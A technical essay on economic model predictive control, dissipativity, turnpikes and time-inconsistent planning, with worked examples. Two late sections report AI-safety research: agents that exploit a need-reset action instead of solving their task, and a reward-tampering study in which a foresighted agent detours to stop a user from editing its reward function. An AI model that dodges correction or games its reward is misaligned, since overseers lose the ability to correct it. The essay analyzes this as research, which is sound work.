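Process engineers have traditionally kept such objectives out of MPC by using two layers. A slow optimizer uses current prices and a steady-state model of the plant to find the most profitable steady state, a state x* together with an input u* that holds the plant there. The MPC layer receives x* as a *setpoint* and keeps the plant near it, using a cost on the distance from x*. Because the MPC layer has no prices, it penalizes a deviation that earns money as much as an equally large one that loses money.

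*Economic MPC* puts money directly into the stage cost, typically as the cost of feed and energy minus the value of the products. It has no setpoint but otherwise works like ordinary MPC. In *Model predictive control lowers barriers to adoption of heat-pump water heaters*, Reyes Premer, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) field-tested a predictive controller that saves money in a similar way. It forecasts when people will draw hot water, heats the tank beforehand and shifts electricity use over time. Energy costs were lower than those of a 240-volt heater with standard controls, by 23% when prices depended on the time of day and by 28% with hourly prices. The heater with the predictive controller runs on 120 volts, so the planning may not account for all of the difference.

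Many engineers still prefer two layers because a single economic planner needs a detailed dynamic model of everything it optimizes and is harder to tune, speed up and maintain.

### Cycles that beat every steady state

The two-layer design also assumes that the best way to run a plant is to keep it still. Dong, Angeli and Strbac (2022), in *Convergent Economic Model Predictive Control through parameter-varying storage functions for dissipativity*, give a small plant for which this is false. It has two state variables:

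x₁(next) = x₂ + u  and  x₂(next) = −x₁

The stage cost is u² + x₁⁴ − 0.5x₁². To hold the plant still, the input u must equal 2x₁, which makes the stage cost 3.5x₁² + x₁⁴. The best steady state is therefore at x₁ = 0, where the stage cost is 0.

If the system starts at (0.5, 0.5) with no input, the state moves to (0.5, −0.5), (−0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), and then returns to the start. Since x₁ is always 0.5 or −0.5, the stage cost is 0.0625 − 0.125 = −0.0625 at every step. No state and input have a lower stage cost, so no trajectory can do better than this cycle. A controller that tracked the best steady state would make no profit.

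*Periodic optimal control of nonlinear constrained systems using economic model predictive control* reports the same effect in a 2020 simulation of a chemical reactor. The raw material can turn into either a useful product or waste, and the controller sets the heating. At the best steady state, about 8.5% of the feed becomes product and 83% becomes waste. The useful reaction speeds up with the square of the raw material's concentration, while the waste reaction speeds up only in proportion to it. Letting the material build up while the reactor is cool and then heating it can therefore yield more product.

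An economic controller that planned ten steps ahead and then joined a 20-step cycle made 5% more product than the best steady state. Longer cycles raised the gain in product to about 8%. In a second test, a penalty on heating changes applied only some of the time, so steady operation was sometimes better than cycling. The controller switched between the two without a new setpoint, and the gain was 2.8%. But a simpler economic planner with no terminal conditions could do worse than the steady state when its horizon was 20 steps or less.

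The same work includes a simulation of a building's cooling system with electricity prices that change every day. The controller was given only the current day's prices, and its electricity bill was 0.1% higher than that of a planner given all future prices.

### What remains of the stability proof

The proof for tracking controllers depends on a stage cost that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, so that the cost V of the best plan keeps falling. An economic stage cost can be lower away from the steady state than at it. V may then not keep falling, so the proof no longer applies.

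Part of it survives if every plan has to end at the best steady state. Let g* be the cost of one step there. As before, the controller can take the rest of its old plan and add one step of resting, so

V(x(1)) ≤ V(x) − g(x, u(0)) + g*

If the step just taken was cheaper than resting, the right-hand side is larger than V(x). V may then rise, and the inequality gives no information about where the state is going. But adding it up over T steps gives

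total cost of T steps ≤ T · g* + V(first state) − V(last state)

V stays bounded when the states and inputs do, so its contribution, divided by T, goes to zero as T grows. The long-run average cost is therefore at most g*, for any horizon that allows a feasible plan. Arastou, Wang and Weyer (2026), in *Analysis of Stability and Performance of Economic Model Predictive Control*, use this argument for plants with many equally good steady states. *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation* (2023) gives a version that replaces the steady state with the best cycle, computed in advance.

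The guarantee allows the plant to cycle, wander or settle, as long as its average cost is no worse than that of resting. It does not cover the cost over a short period.

### Staying in range

A planner without terminal conditions lacks even this guarantee. Grüne illustrates this with the plant from the standard example, x(next) = 2x + u, but with a stage cost of u² alone. The state must stay between −2 and 2. Although the stage cost doesn't depend on the state, the best place for the plant to rest is 0, because staying there needs no input.

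Without any input, a state that starts at x > 0 would reach 2^N · x after N steps. If that is more than 2, the edge of the range, the optimal plan uses just enough input to end exactly at 2. This happens for every positive start if the horizon is long enough, because the objective doesn't include anything after the last step.

An input at one step has twice as much effect on the final state as an equal input one step later. The cheapest plan therefore makes each input half as large as the one before, and the first input is

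u(0) = −3 · 2^(N−1) · (2^N · x − 2) / (4^N − 1)

The closed loop comes to rest where this input exactly cancels the doubling, which requires u(0) = −x. Solving this gives

x = 6 · 2^N / (4^N + 2)

With N = 2, the plant settles at 1.33. From there, the controller plans an input of −1.33, which keeps the state at 1.33, and then one of −0.67, which would let it rise to 2. As with the earlier two-step controller that never settled, the controller never applies the second planned input, so the state never rises. It incurs a cost of 1.78 at every step, although resting at 0 would cost nothing.

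| Horizon N | The plant settles at | Average cost per step | Total cost from x = 1 if every plan must end at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.78 | 3.05 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 3.003 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.035 | 3.00001 |

Each extra step of horizon eventually cuts the average cost to about a quarter of its previous value, so the average cost tends to 0. The last column shows the results with a terminal condition that requires every plan to end at 0. The state then goes to 0 for every horizon. The total cost is 4 for N = 1 and close to 3, the lowest possible from x = 1, for N ≥ 2.

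### Storage functions and the rotated cost

Although the cost u² has no target, the plant ends up near 0 when the horizon is long because of a property called *strict dissipativity*. *Dissipativity in economic model predictive control* (Müller, 2019) surveys the property's role and traces the underlying concept to the control theorist Jan Willems.

A plant with a given stage cost and limits is strictly dissipative with respect to the steady state x* if there is a function S of the state, called the *storage function*, with two properties. S never falls below some fixed number on the allowed states. And for every allowed state and input that lead to another allowed state,

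S(f(x, u)) − S(x) ≤ g(x, u) − g* − ρ(distance from x to x*)

Here ρ is zero when the distance is zero and grows without limit as the distance grows. If the inequality holds without the ρ term, the plant is merely *dissipative*.

The names come from an analogy with energy. The extra cost of a step, compared with resting, is the energy supplied to the plant, and S is the energy stored in it. The inequality means that the stored energy never grows by more than the energy supplied. Strict dissipativity also requires the plant to lose some energy at every step it spends away from x*, as a machine with friction does.

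The *rotated cost* is the stage cost with the change in storage taken into account:

L(x, u) = g(x, u) − g* + S(x) − S(f(x, u))

Under strict dissipativity, L is at least ρ of the state's distance from x*. L is therefore a tracking cost like those used to hold a setpoint, zero when the plant rests at x* and positive whenever the state is anywhere else.

In the stay-in-range example, g* is 0 and S(x) = −x²/2 works. The rotated cost is

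u² − x²/2 + (2x + u)²/2 = 1.5x² + 2xu + 1.5u²

This equals (x + u)² + x²/2 + u²/2, which is positive unless x and u are both zero. The storage function is never less than −2, because the state must stay between −2 and 2.

When you add up the rotated cost over a plan, the storage terms cancel except for the first and the last. For this plant,

total of u² = total rotated cost + x(0)²/2 − x(N)²/2

The starting state is fixed, so a planner that minimizes effort is minimizing a tracking cost minus a bonus of x(N)²/2 for ending far from zero. The bonus explains the drift to the edge. It is never more than 2, so in a long plan it can't offset the cost of staying away from zero at many steps.

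A terminal condition removes the effect of the bonus. If every plan has to end at x*, the last storage term is the same for all plans, so the original cost and the rotated cost lead to the same plan. The tracking proof then applies to the rotated cost, and the plant settles at x*. A terminal cost E also works if it satisfies the inequality for tracking controllers with g* added on the right:

E(f(x, u)) ≤ E(x) − g(x, u) + g*

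The designer can run the controller without calculating S. Knowing that such a function exists is enough, but showing this can be hard. Grüne notes that numerical methods for finding storage functions face the curse of dimensionality, as Bellman's table does.

### The turnpike property

Long plans for a strictly dissipative plant typically spend most of their steps near one steady state. From x = 2, the best 20-step plan in the stay-in-range example takes the state through about 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on toward zero, and in the last few steps the state rises again to 0.5, 1 and 2. Ten of the plan's states are more than 0.1 from zero. The best 200-step plan also has ten such states, so it spends all the extra steps near zero.

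Economists call this the *turnpike property*, after the American word for a toll highway. On a long enough trip, the fastest route goes to the highway even if it is out of the way, stays on it for most of the journey and leaves it near the end. Formally, for any distance and any bounded set of starting states, there is a number C such that an optimal plan from any of those states spends at most C steps farther than that distance from x*, however long the plan is.

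Strict dissipativity implies the turnpike property if the controller can reach x* from every allowed start, with one upper bound on the cost for all of them. An optimal plan costs no more than going to x* and staying there, and the change in storage adds only a bounded amount, so the plan's total rotated cost has a bound that doesn't depend on the horizon. Each step far from x* adds at least a fixed amount to that total, so the number of such steps also has a bound that doesn't depend on the horizon.

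In *On Turnpike and Dissipativity Properties of Continuous-Time Optimal Control Problems*, Faulwasser, Korda and colleagues (2015) prove, conversely, that if optimal plans have a turnpike at a steady state, then no other way of running the plant has a lower average cost. An engineer can therefore solve the problem for several horizons and check the plans for a turnpike. Finding one in a few cases is good evidence, though not proof, that the plant should be held at that steady state.

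The turnpike also explains why the planner without terminal conditions improves as its horizon grows. The finite horizon distorts the end of the plan most, and a longer horizon moves that end further from the input that the controller applies. Grüne shows that under strict dissipativity and some continuity conditions, the plant settles in a region around x* that shrinks as the horizon grows, and the average cost is at most g* plus an error that shrinks to zero. For a fixed horizon, this error recurs at every step, so the total excess cost keeps growing. In the table, for example, the three-step planner incurs 0.53 at every step indefinitely.

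### When an open-ended objective acts like a setpoint

According to *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021), Harry Klopf argued in 1982 that theories based on holding a setpoint were too limiting to explain intelligence, and he favoured theories in which a system maximizes an open-ended objective. In control, the two kinds of objective often lead to the same behaviour.

Grüne describes an investor who starts each period with the return on the last investment, reinvests part of it and consumes the rest. An investment of x returns 5x^0.34, and the investor maximizes the sum of the logarithms of consumption. More consumption is always better, so the objective has no target, but the best long plans keep the investment close to 2.23 most of the time. At that level, a small increase in investment raises the return by only the amount added, so a larger steady investment would leave less to consume.

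This setpoint comes from diminishing returns in the plant. If every unit invested returned two units, the best plan for the same objective would increase the investment until the last few steps, and a longer horizon would lead to a larger fortune.

The stay-in-range cost shows how exact the conditions are. Suppose the plant is x(next) = ax + u, the stage cost is u², and a controller minimizes the cost in the long run.

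| Multiplier a | State unlimited | State between −2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | settles at 0 | settles at 0 |
| 1 | stays where it is | stays where it is |
| −1 | alternates between x and −x | alternates between x and −x |
| 2 | grows forever | settles at 0 |

Grüne's conditions imply that, for this cost, the plant without limits is strictly dissipative exactly when a is between −1 and 1. With limits on both sides of 0, it is strictly dissipative for every a except 1 and −1.

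With a = 2, no limits and zero input, the inequality requires S to fall by at least ρ each time the state doubles, so S has no lower bound and strict dissipativity fails. Growth and rest have the same cost here, so minimizing cost does not favor rest. With a = −1 and zero input, the state returns to its start after two steps, and so does S. The inequality then requires the two steps to have a higher total cost than resting, but their cost is zero. For the same reason, any cycle away from x* whose cost is no higher than that of resting for the same number of steps rules out strict dissipativity.

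The case a = 1 occurs in practice. Arastou and colleagues study water networks in which pumping is the only cost, so many tank levels are equally good in the long run. They prove that the plant approaches the set of best steady states if it is strictly dissipative with respect to that whole set. To make the plant settle at one level, they add a term to the stage cost, which slightly reduces performance.

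Two general results narrow down when cycling can beat steady operation. A linear plant with convex limits and a strictly convex stage cost is strictly dissipative under a mild technical condition, so staying at its best steady state is optimal. A cycle can do better only if the problem departs from this setting, for example through the dip in Dong's cost function, the reactor's nonlinear chemistry or prices that change over time. Müller shows that if a plant is not even dissipative and the controller can steer it freely near x*, then some cycle has a strictly lower average cost than x*.

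Economic MPC does not always find that cycle. According to *Linearly discounted economic MPC without terminal conditions for periodic optimal operation* (Schwenkel, Hadorn and colleagues, 2022), a standard planner without terminal conditions can stay far from the best average cost however long its horizon is, because of the way successive plans interact. The paper's planner gives later steps steadily less weight. Its gap to the best average cost vanishes as the horizon grows, and the designer doesn't need to know the length of the cycle. For planners with terminal conditions, *On stability and non-averaged performance of economic MPC with terminal conditions* (2026) proves stability for a wider class of cycles than earlier work and bounds the cost itself as well as its average.

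Engineers sometimes want the plant to rest even when cycling is more profitable, because constant change can be unsafe. Dong and colleagues add the dissipation inequality to the search as a constraint and let the planner adjust the storage function within fixed limits. Every step that is more profitable than resting has to lower the storage function, which can't fall below a fixed value, so the plant can earn only limited extra profit before it has to settle. In simulation, a stricter constraint made the plant settle sooner and earn less before settling. *Convergence Filters for Efficient Economic MPC of Non-dissipative Systems* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses other constraints for the same purpose and tests them on a simulated reactor.

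Random disturbances keep the state from settling at the setpoint, but it still tends to stay nearby. Suppose a push of 0.1 or −0.1, each equally likely, acts on the stay-in-range plant at every step, and the controller applies −1.5x, the best input for an infinite horizon without pushes. In the long run, the state is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2. *On the relationship between stochastic turnpike and dissipativity notions* (Schießl, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to such cases by replacing the steady state with a stationary probability distribution.

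### Bounded goals for AI agents

Some AI researchers propose giving agents bounded goals. They argue that an agent that only has to keep a few quantities near their set levels gains nothing more once they are there, so it has less incentive to take extreme actions than an agent that maximizes something without limit. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) raises probably the best objection, that limiting the reward doesn't tie the agent to its task. The experiment gave simulated agents three needs that grow over time and rewarded any reduction in them, on top of a reward for finding a key, opening a door and reaching a goal. Over an episode the need rewards cancel like storage terms, so they can't add up to more than 0.75. Agents trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm solved the task in 71 of 80 runs, but in only 2 of 80 when they also had an action that reset their needs.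 In every layout checked, some way of solving the task gave a total reward above 0.75, so the best policy would still have solved it. The failure came from learning, and with a penalty of 0.1 for each use of the reset action, agents solved the task in every run. The evidence comes from one learning algorithm in two small grid worlds. It doesn't refute the argument about extreme actions, but it shows that an agent with a bounded goal may satisfy the goal and neglect its task.

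## Why re-optimized plans are not carried out

In the standard example with a horizon of three and no terminal cost, the best plan from x = 1 is to apply the inputs −1.5, −0.5 and 0. The controller applies −1.5, and the state goes to 0.5, as the model predicted. The controller then searches again and applies −0.75 instead of the planned −0.5.

The plan changes because the first search adds up the costs of steps 0, 1 and 2, while the second adds up the costs of steps 1, 2 and 3. Under the old plan, the state would be back at 1 by step 3, and the first search did not include the cost of that step. With it included, keeping the old inputs costs 0.75 + 1 = 1.75, while the new plan costs 1.

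| Horizon | First input | Next state | Second input as planned | Second input as applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| 4 | −1.6 | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.64 |
| 5 | −1.615 | 0.385 | −0.615 | −0.621 |
| 3, with terminal cost 4.236x² | −1.618 | 0.382 | −0.618 | −0.618 |

The gap shrinks as the horizon grows. It disappears when the terminal cost is the exact value function, because every search then minimizes the cost of all future steps. Keeping the final step fixed also removes it. If the controller always plans up to step 3, it has two steps left after the first input, so its gain is 1 and it applies −0.5 as planned. This is Bellman's principle of optimality, which holds only while the set of costs stays the same.

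Abandoning the plan lowers the total cost here. Carried out in full, the three-step plan has a cost of 4 and leaves the state at 1, from which even the best controller would add another 4.24. With a new search at every step, the first three steps have a cost of 4.27, but they leave the state at 0.125, and the total cost never exceeds 4.33. The stability proof for planners with a terminal cost also holds when the plan changes in this way.

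### Reasons for a change of plan

A controller may depart from its plan because its window moves, but the most common reason is new information. In the earlier example with a wrong multiplier, the controller planned to apply −0.618 at the second step but applied −0.94 because the measured state was higher than predicted. Its policy, u = −1.618x, did not change. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, therefore compare policies instead of plans. An agent is *time-consistent* if its searches at different times agree on what to do in every situation that could arise.

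Preferences can also shift with time. Lattimore and Hutter cite the finding that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later choose $100 immediately over $110 the next day. *Hyperbolic discounting* produces this reversal. For example, dividing each sum by one plus the delay in days makes the $110 worth 3.44 and the $100 worth 3.23 at first, but 55 and 100 thirty days later. *Geometric discounting* multiplies a sum by the same factor for each day of delay, so the preferred option is the same on both dates.

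Kleinberg and Oren's *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (2014) describes someone who has to send a package. Suppose the effort of sending it costs 10 and each day of delay adds 1, so the best time to send it is today. If costs feel 1.5 times as large on the day they fall due, sending the package today feels like 15 and sending it tomorrow feels like 11. The comparison is the same tomorrow, so the person puts it off again.

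Adding two consistent objectives can produce an inconsistent one. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) shows this with an agent that chooses between work and play and hardly values future play. Suppose the agent values play at 1 today and at nothing on later days, and values each day of work at 0.5, discounted by 0.9 per day. Always working is worth 5, and playing once and then always working is worth 5.5. The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow, but it makes the same calculation every day and always plays, which is worth only 1 when valued today.

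Some measures of risk don't combine consistently over time, so the best plan at the start may not be the best one later. Suppose a coin toss pays nothing on tails and offers a choice between 4 and 6 on heads, and the player scores each option by its mean minus half its variance. Before the toss, planning to take the 4 has mean 2 and variance 4, so it scores 0. Planning to take the 6 has mean 3 and variance 9, so it scores −1.5. The player therefore plans to take the 4, but once the coin lands on heads, nothing is uncertain and the player takes the 6. Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, mention a related pattern in models of gamblers who misjudge probabilities. The gamblers plan to leave the casino if they lose and stay if they win, and then do the opposite.

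Finally, the search itself can change the plan even when the objective and the information stay the same. If two routes around a tree are equally good under the objective, a sampling planner may choose the left one in one round and the right one in the next.

An engineer can separate these causes in simulation by using the controller's own model as the plant. Every prediction then comes true, so new information can't have caused any remaining change in the plan. If two searches from the same state return different plans, the solver caused the change. If planning to a fixed end date removes the change, the window caused it.

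### A planner that never collects

Suppose a claim is worth 100 now and grows by 10% for every step its holder waits to cash it. The holder can cash it only once, and the claim has no value until then. A planner with a five-step horizon can cash it now or up to four steps later.

| Step | Value of the claim | Planned step for cashing | Expected cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4 | 146 |
| 1 | 110 | 5 | 161 |
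| 4 | 146 | 8 | 214 |
| 100 | 1.38 million | 104 | 2.02 million |

Each plan is optimal for its window and the model is exact, yet the planner never receives anything. With a horizon of one, it would cash in immediately and get 100, so a longer horizon makes the result worse here.

A better terminal cost can't help, because waiting one more step to cash the claim always pays more. A deadline does help, since a planner whose window always ends at step 9 cashes the claim then, for 236. Discounting also helps if it outpaces the growth. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, waiting one step multiplies the claim's present value by 0.99, so the planner cashes immediately.

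Robot controllers can have the same problem. Suppose a robot is one metre from its goal, and each plan must get it there within five moves while minimizing the sum of the squared move lengths. The best plan is five moves of 20 centimetres. But if the robot replans after each move, every new plan allows five more moves, so the robot covers only a fifth of the remaining distance each time. After five moves it is still about 33 centimetres away.

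*LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a network trained to plan for simulated robots, and calls it "horizon-reset procrastination". Each plan consisted of five blocks of five actions, and the training objective scored only the distance to the goal after the last block. The plans therefore came closest to the goal at the fifth block, even when the goal was one block away.

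They changed the objective to reward reaching the goal by the time the recorded movement had reached it, and staying there afterwards. On PushT, a block-pushing task, the new controller succeeded in 94% of 50 trials when it replanned after every block of actions, and in 88% when it carried out whole plans. The CEM planner's success rates were 34% and 90%, respectively. Postponement is a plausible cause of the CEM planner's gap, since CEM planners for these models usually score only the final predicted state. If so, frequent replanning, which repairs model errors, did harm here by letting the planner keep putting off reaching the goal, and carrying out whole plans limited the delay.

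### The horizon problem in AIXI

Marcus Hutter encountered this difficulty in the theory of AIXI, an idealized agent that weights every computable environment by its simplicity and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes how far ahead the agent should look as the only significant arbitrary choice left in the model.

Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, shows why planning over a moving window is a bad answer. An agent can act once, and acting at step k gives a reward of (k − 1)/k, so the reward is 0 at step 1, 1/2 at step 2 and 2/3 at step 3. With a window of two steps, the best plan is always to wait one step and then act, so the agent never acts. Chess programs also use moving windows, but Lattimore and Hutter, who give nearly the same example, think that serious trouble is rare in games because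 few games have such a reward structure.

An infinite horizon doesn't solve the problem. In another of Hutter's examples, an agent that works for s days in a row can then take s² days of holiday. With a known lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is ten days of work and a hundred of holiday. The longer the lifetime, the longer the agent should work first, and in the limit it works forever. This agent never takes its holiday even though it never changes its plan, so inconsistency isn't the cause.

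A fixed lifetime avoids both failures, but the designer usually doesn't know how long the agent will run. Hutter also considers a horizon that grows with the agent's age, just as people of age k perhaps plan no more than k years ahead. A hard window that grows too fast can also give very poor results. A footnote in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* warns of this for a window that ends at step k².

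Lattimore and Hutter prove exactly which ways of weighting future rewards are safe. Let w(k, t) be the weight that the agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. The agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a number α with

w(k, t) = α · w(1, t) for every t from k onward

The weights may shrink or grow together, but their ratios must stay the same. If the ratio between two dates changes, the preference between some pair of rewards on those dates will reverse, and the inconsistency will show in any environment that offers that choice.

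With a three-step window, the agent at step 1 gives steps 2, 3 and 4 the weights 1, 1 and 0. At step 2 it gives them the weights 1, 1 and 1, which are not a multiple of the first set, so the window fails the test. A fixed lifetime and geometric discounting both pass, and geometric discounting is the only consistent rule in which the weight depends only on the delay.

Other time-consistent rules set a reward's weight by its date. Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines discounting this way, so a reward at step t has the same weight whenever the agent considers it. With a weight of 1/(t(t + 1)), half of the remaining weight at step k lies in the next k steps, so the agent looks further ahead over time without contradicting its earlier plans. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results to time-consistent weights that fall faster than geometric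 ones.

Small departures from the condition do limited harm. Lattimore and Hutter bound the agent's loss, measured with its initial weights, by adding up the changes in its weights from step to step. If an agent discounts by 0.9 per step, ignores everything more than about 50 steps ahead and earns at most 1 per step, its loss is at most about 0.09, out of a possible total of about 9. With a window of H equally weighted steps, a new step goes from weight 0 to weight 1 each time the window moves forward. The bound is then 2H, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed H.

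### Strotz's three agents

The economist Robert Strotz studied people whose preferences shift with time in 1955 and described three ways they might act. Hernández and Possamaï (2021), in *Me, myself and I*, summarize them:

- A *precommitted* agent chooses a plan once and keeps to it, even when it would later prefer something else.
- A *naive* agent chooses the best plan at each moment and doesn't foresee that it will revise it.
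- A *sophisticated* agent foresees its revisions and looks for the best plan among those it will actually follow.

With the growing claim and a five-step window, the precommitted agent cashes at step 4 for 146, and the naive agent never cashes.

Ordinary MPC fits Hu and Zhou's definition of the naive agent almost word for word, since that agent solves the whole problem at every moment but can implement the solution only at that moment. Huang, Nguyen-Huu and Zhou (2019), in *General Stopping Behaviors of Naïve and Non-Committed Sophisticated Agents*, add that such an agent in effect solves the precommitted agent's problem again at every state and time. A planning controller does this too, and its model includes a forecast of its own later inputs that is usually wrong. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) describes time inconsistency as bad planning by an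 agent that incorrectly anticipates its own actions.

The match is limited because Strotz's agents want different things on different days. An engineer who chooses a three-step window wants a low total cost throughout, and uses the window only because a longer search takes a lot of computation. Revising the plan helped in the standard example because this goal stayed the same. The fixed goal also gives the engineer a standard that Strotz's agents lack, since the controller's results over a long run can show whether the revisions did any good.

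Huang and colleagues note that the three agents behave identically when the objective is time-consistent. An MPC controller with the exact value function as its terminal cost behaves as any of the three would.

### Is the sophisticated agent wiser?

Economists analyse the sophisticated agent as a game between its present and future selves. Each step has its own player, who chooses only that step's action and judges the result by that step's preferences. In an equilibrium, no player gains by changing their action while the others keep theirs.

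The two-step controller that held the state at 1 forever shows what this can achieve. Suppose its search assumes that the next input will follow the rule −Kx. It then minimizes

x² + u² + (1 + K²)(2x + u)²

and the best input is −2(1 + K²)/(2 + K²) · x. In equilibrium this has to be the same rule, −Kx, which gives K = 1.544. The state now shrinks to 0.456 of its value at each step, and the total cost is 4.27x², less than 1% above the best possible. The window is as short as before, and only the forecast of the controller's own behaviour has improved.

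Hu and Zhou reach such an equilibrium by having the naive agent observe its actual behavior, use it to forecast its later actions, and choose again. In their stopping problems, where the agent decides when to quit, this takes at most T − 1 rounds for T periods. Applying the method to the two-step controller raises the gain from 1 to 1.33, then 1.47, then 1.52, and one round is enough to make the plant settle.

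For the growing claim, the procedure never ends. If all later selves will wait forever, it is best to cash it now, and if all later selves will cash it at once, it is best to wait one step, so the procedure alternates between the two answers. Hu and Zhou's bound depends on a last period in which the agent has to stop, and the growing claim has no such period.

The claim has five equilibria. In each, the player at every fifth step would cash and everyone else would wait. The player at a cashing step can't gain by waiting, because the next cashing step is outside the window. The equilibria pay 100, 110, 121, 133 or 146, depending on when the first cashing step comes. Lattimore and Hutter found two equilibria in their version, which has a two-step window. They suggest that the first player could pick the better one, but they also take the ambiguity as a reason to avoid the situation by using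 consistent weights. Hernández and Possamaï cite a result that infinite-horizon problems without geometric discounting usually have several equilibria with different payoffs.

*Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009) questions whether a moving-window planner should predict its own later decisions. To predict tomorrow's decision, the planner has to consider costs up to the end of tomorrow's window, one step beyond its own, so it might as well count those costs today. Repeating the argument extends the window forever, which leaves no moving window. The gain of 1.544 comes from a planner that predicts its next input but ignores the costs beyond its window. Counting them would give a gain of 1.618.

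Foreseeing their own delays helps people who overweight the present in some cases but not in others. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) models this bias by multiplying every immediate cost or reward by a factor b. Suppose b = 2, and a report costs 1 to write on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday and 2.25 on Saturday. On Thursday, a naive agent weighs 2 for writing now against 1.5 for writing on Friday, and waits. On Friday it weighs 3 against 2.25 and waits again, so it writes the report on Saturday at a cost of 2.25. A sophisticated agent foresees the Friday delay, so on Thursday it weighs 2 against Saturday's 2.25 and writes the report. In general, the sophisticated agent's cost is never more than b times the lowest possible cost, while the naive agent's can be higher by a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the task.

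The order reverses for rewards. Suppose an agent can take a prize once, and the prize is worth 1, 1.5, 2.25 or 3.375 on four successive days. The naive agent keeps planning to wait for the last day but takes 2.25 on the third. The sophisticated agent knows it would not wait past the third day, so it would take the prize on the second. Because it knows that too, it takes 1 on the first day. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the naive agent always gets at least 1/b of the best reward, while the sophisticated agent may get an exponentially small share.

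When an agent with imperfect foresight faces costs, the guarantee still holds if it overestimates its bias, with its estimate in place of b, but if it underestimates its bias, it can do as badly as a naive agent.

*Is a sophisticated agent always a wise one?* (Zhang, 2023) gives examples in which each kind of agent does worse than it could, as judged by every one of its selves. In the naive agent's problem, the agent at time t wants its input to be zero now and to rise steadily by 2 per unit of time until the end. The cost is the total distance between the actual input and this line. Because the line always starts at zero, the naive agent always applies zero. If L is the time remaining, its cost is L². If it instead always applied an input equal to the time remaining, the cost would be 5L²/6, a sixth lower for every self.

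In Zhang's other example, the sophisticated agent's only equilibrium is to do nothing, at a cost of zero, while another course of action has a negative cost at every moment before the end. Players in an ordinary game may settle for a bad equilibrium because they don't trust one another. Zhang sees no reason for an agent to distrust its future selves, but leaves open what the agent should do instead.

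### Agents that foresee a change of objective

So far the preferences have shifted on a known schedule, but someone else may also change the objective. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that choose each action by scoring predicted futures with their current reward function. If a user later edits this function, the agent starts optimizing something different, so its behaviour is time-inconsistent. The paper distinguishes agents that account for such changes when planning from agents that ignore them. These correspond to Strotz's sophisticated and naive agents, respectively.

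Their example is an agent that gathers rocks or diamonds. It has ten steps, and its reward function currently counts rocks. The direct route yields ten rocks but passes a user, who will change the reward function after the first step to count diamonds instead. A detour avoids the user and yields nine rocks.

An agent that foresees the effect of the edit predicts that it would gather diamonds after the first step. Under its current reward function, the direct route then scores 1 and the detour scores 9, so the agent avoids the user. Everitt and colleagues find that the optimal agent of this kind preserves its initial reward function. They connect this with Steve Omohundro's argument that agents will want to protect their reward functions so that their later actions keep serving the current one.

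An agent that ignores the effect of the edit predicts that it will keep gathering rocks whatever the user does. The direct route scores 10 in its plan, so it walks past the user, accepts the new function and starts gathering diamonds. This agent is easy to correct because of the same wrong forecast that kept the claim from ever being fulfilled.

Ordinary MPC belongs to the second kind. When an operator changes the setpoint between two rounds, the next search uses the new one. Earlier searches take no steps to prevent the change, because each treats its current setpoint as permanent. This holds only if the model leaves out how the operator affects later searches, and only for changes to the objective. If the user were going to take away the robot's gripper instead, both kinds of agent would predict fewer rocks on the direct route and take the detour.

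## Where selection ends and control begins

Suppose the planner in the standard example looks one step ahead, with a terminal cost of 4x², and the state is x = 1. An input u then has a total cost of 1 + u² + 4(2 + u)². The planner scores the inputs −1, −1.5 and −2 at 6, 4.25 and 5, and the controller applies −1.5. The state goes to 0.5, and the states that the other two inputs would have produced never occur. The simplest account of where selection ends in this machine rests on three premises:

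1. The planner compares many options inside its model.
2. Trying an option in the model has no effect on the plant, so a trial costs only computing time.
3. Only one input reaches the plant, and the controller can't take it back.

If all three hold, the boundary is the moment when the controller applies an input.

### Demski's criteria, applied to MPC

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski tries several ways to make the distinction precise and finds counterexamples to most of them. A planning controller is a good test because it should count as both selection and control.

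Feedback quality does not reliably separate selection from control. The distinction would be that a search can score any option exactly, whereas a controller gets feedback only when it is too late to change anything. The off-road vehicle partly fits this, since its computer can score any steering sequence but gets the real result of only one. But game programs search with rough estimates of how good a position is, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer still selects nothing. In a planning controller with an exact sensor, the plant can even give better feedback than the search. In the example above, the true future cost is 4.236x², not 4x², so the search scores the options −1 and −1.5 slightly too low.

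Another candidate is whether a choice changes later choices. Trying −1 in the model doesn't change the score of −1.5. Applying −1 to the plant leaves the state at 1 instead of 0.5, and every later option starts from there. By this criterion, control begins when the controller applies an input to the plant. Demski's counterexample is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown odds. A pull doesn't change the machines, but the player keeps the gain or loss from every pull, and so has to weigh learning about the machines against playing the best one so far. Demski counts this as control. The same can happen with a plant. If someone reset the standard example to x = 1 after every input, no input would affect the next step, but a controller that didn't know the multiplier would still incur the loss from each test.

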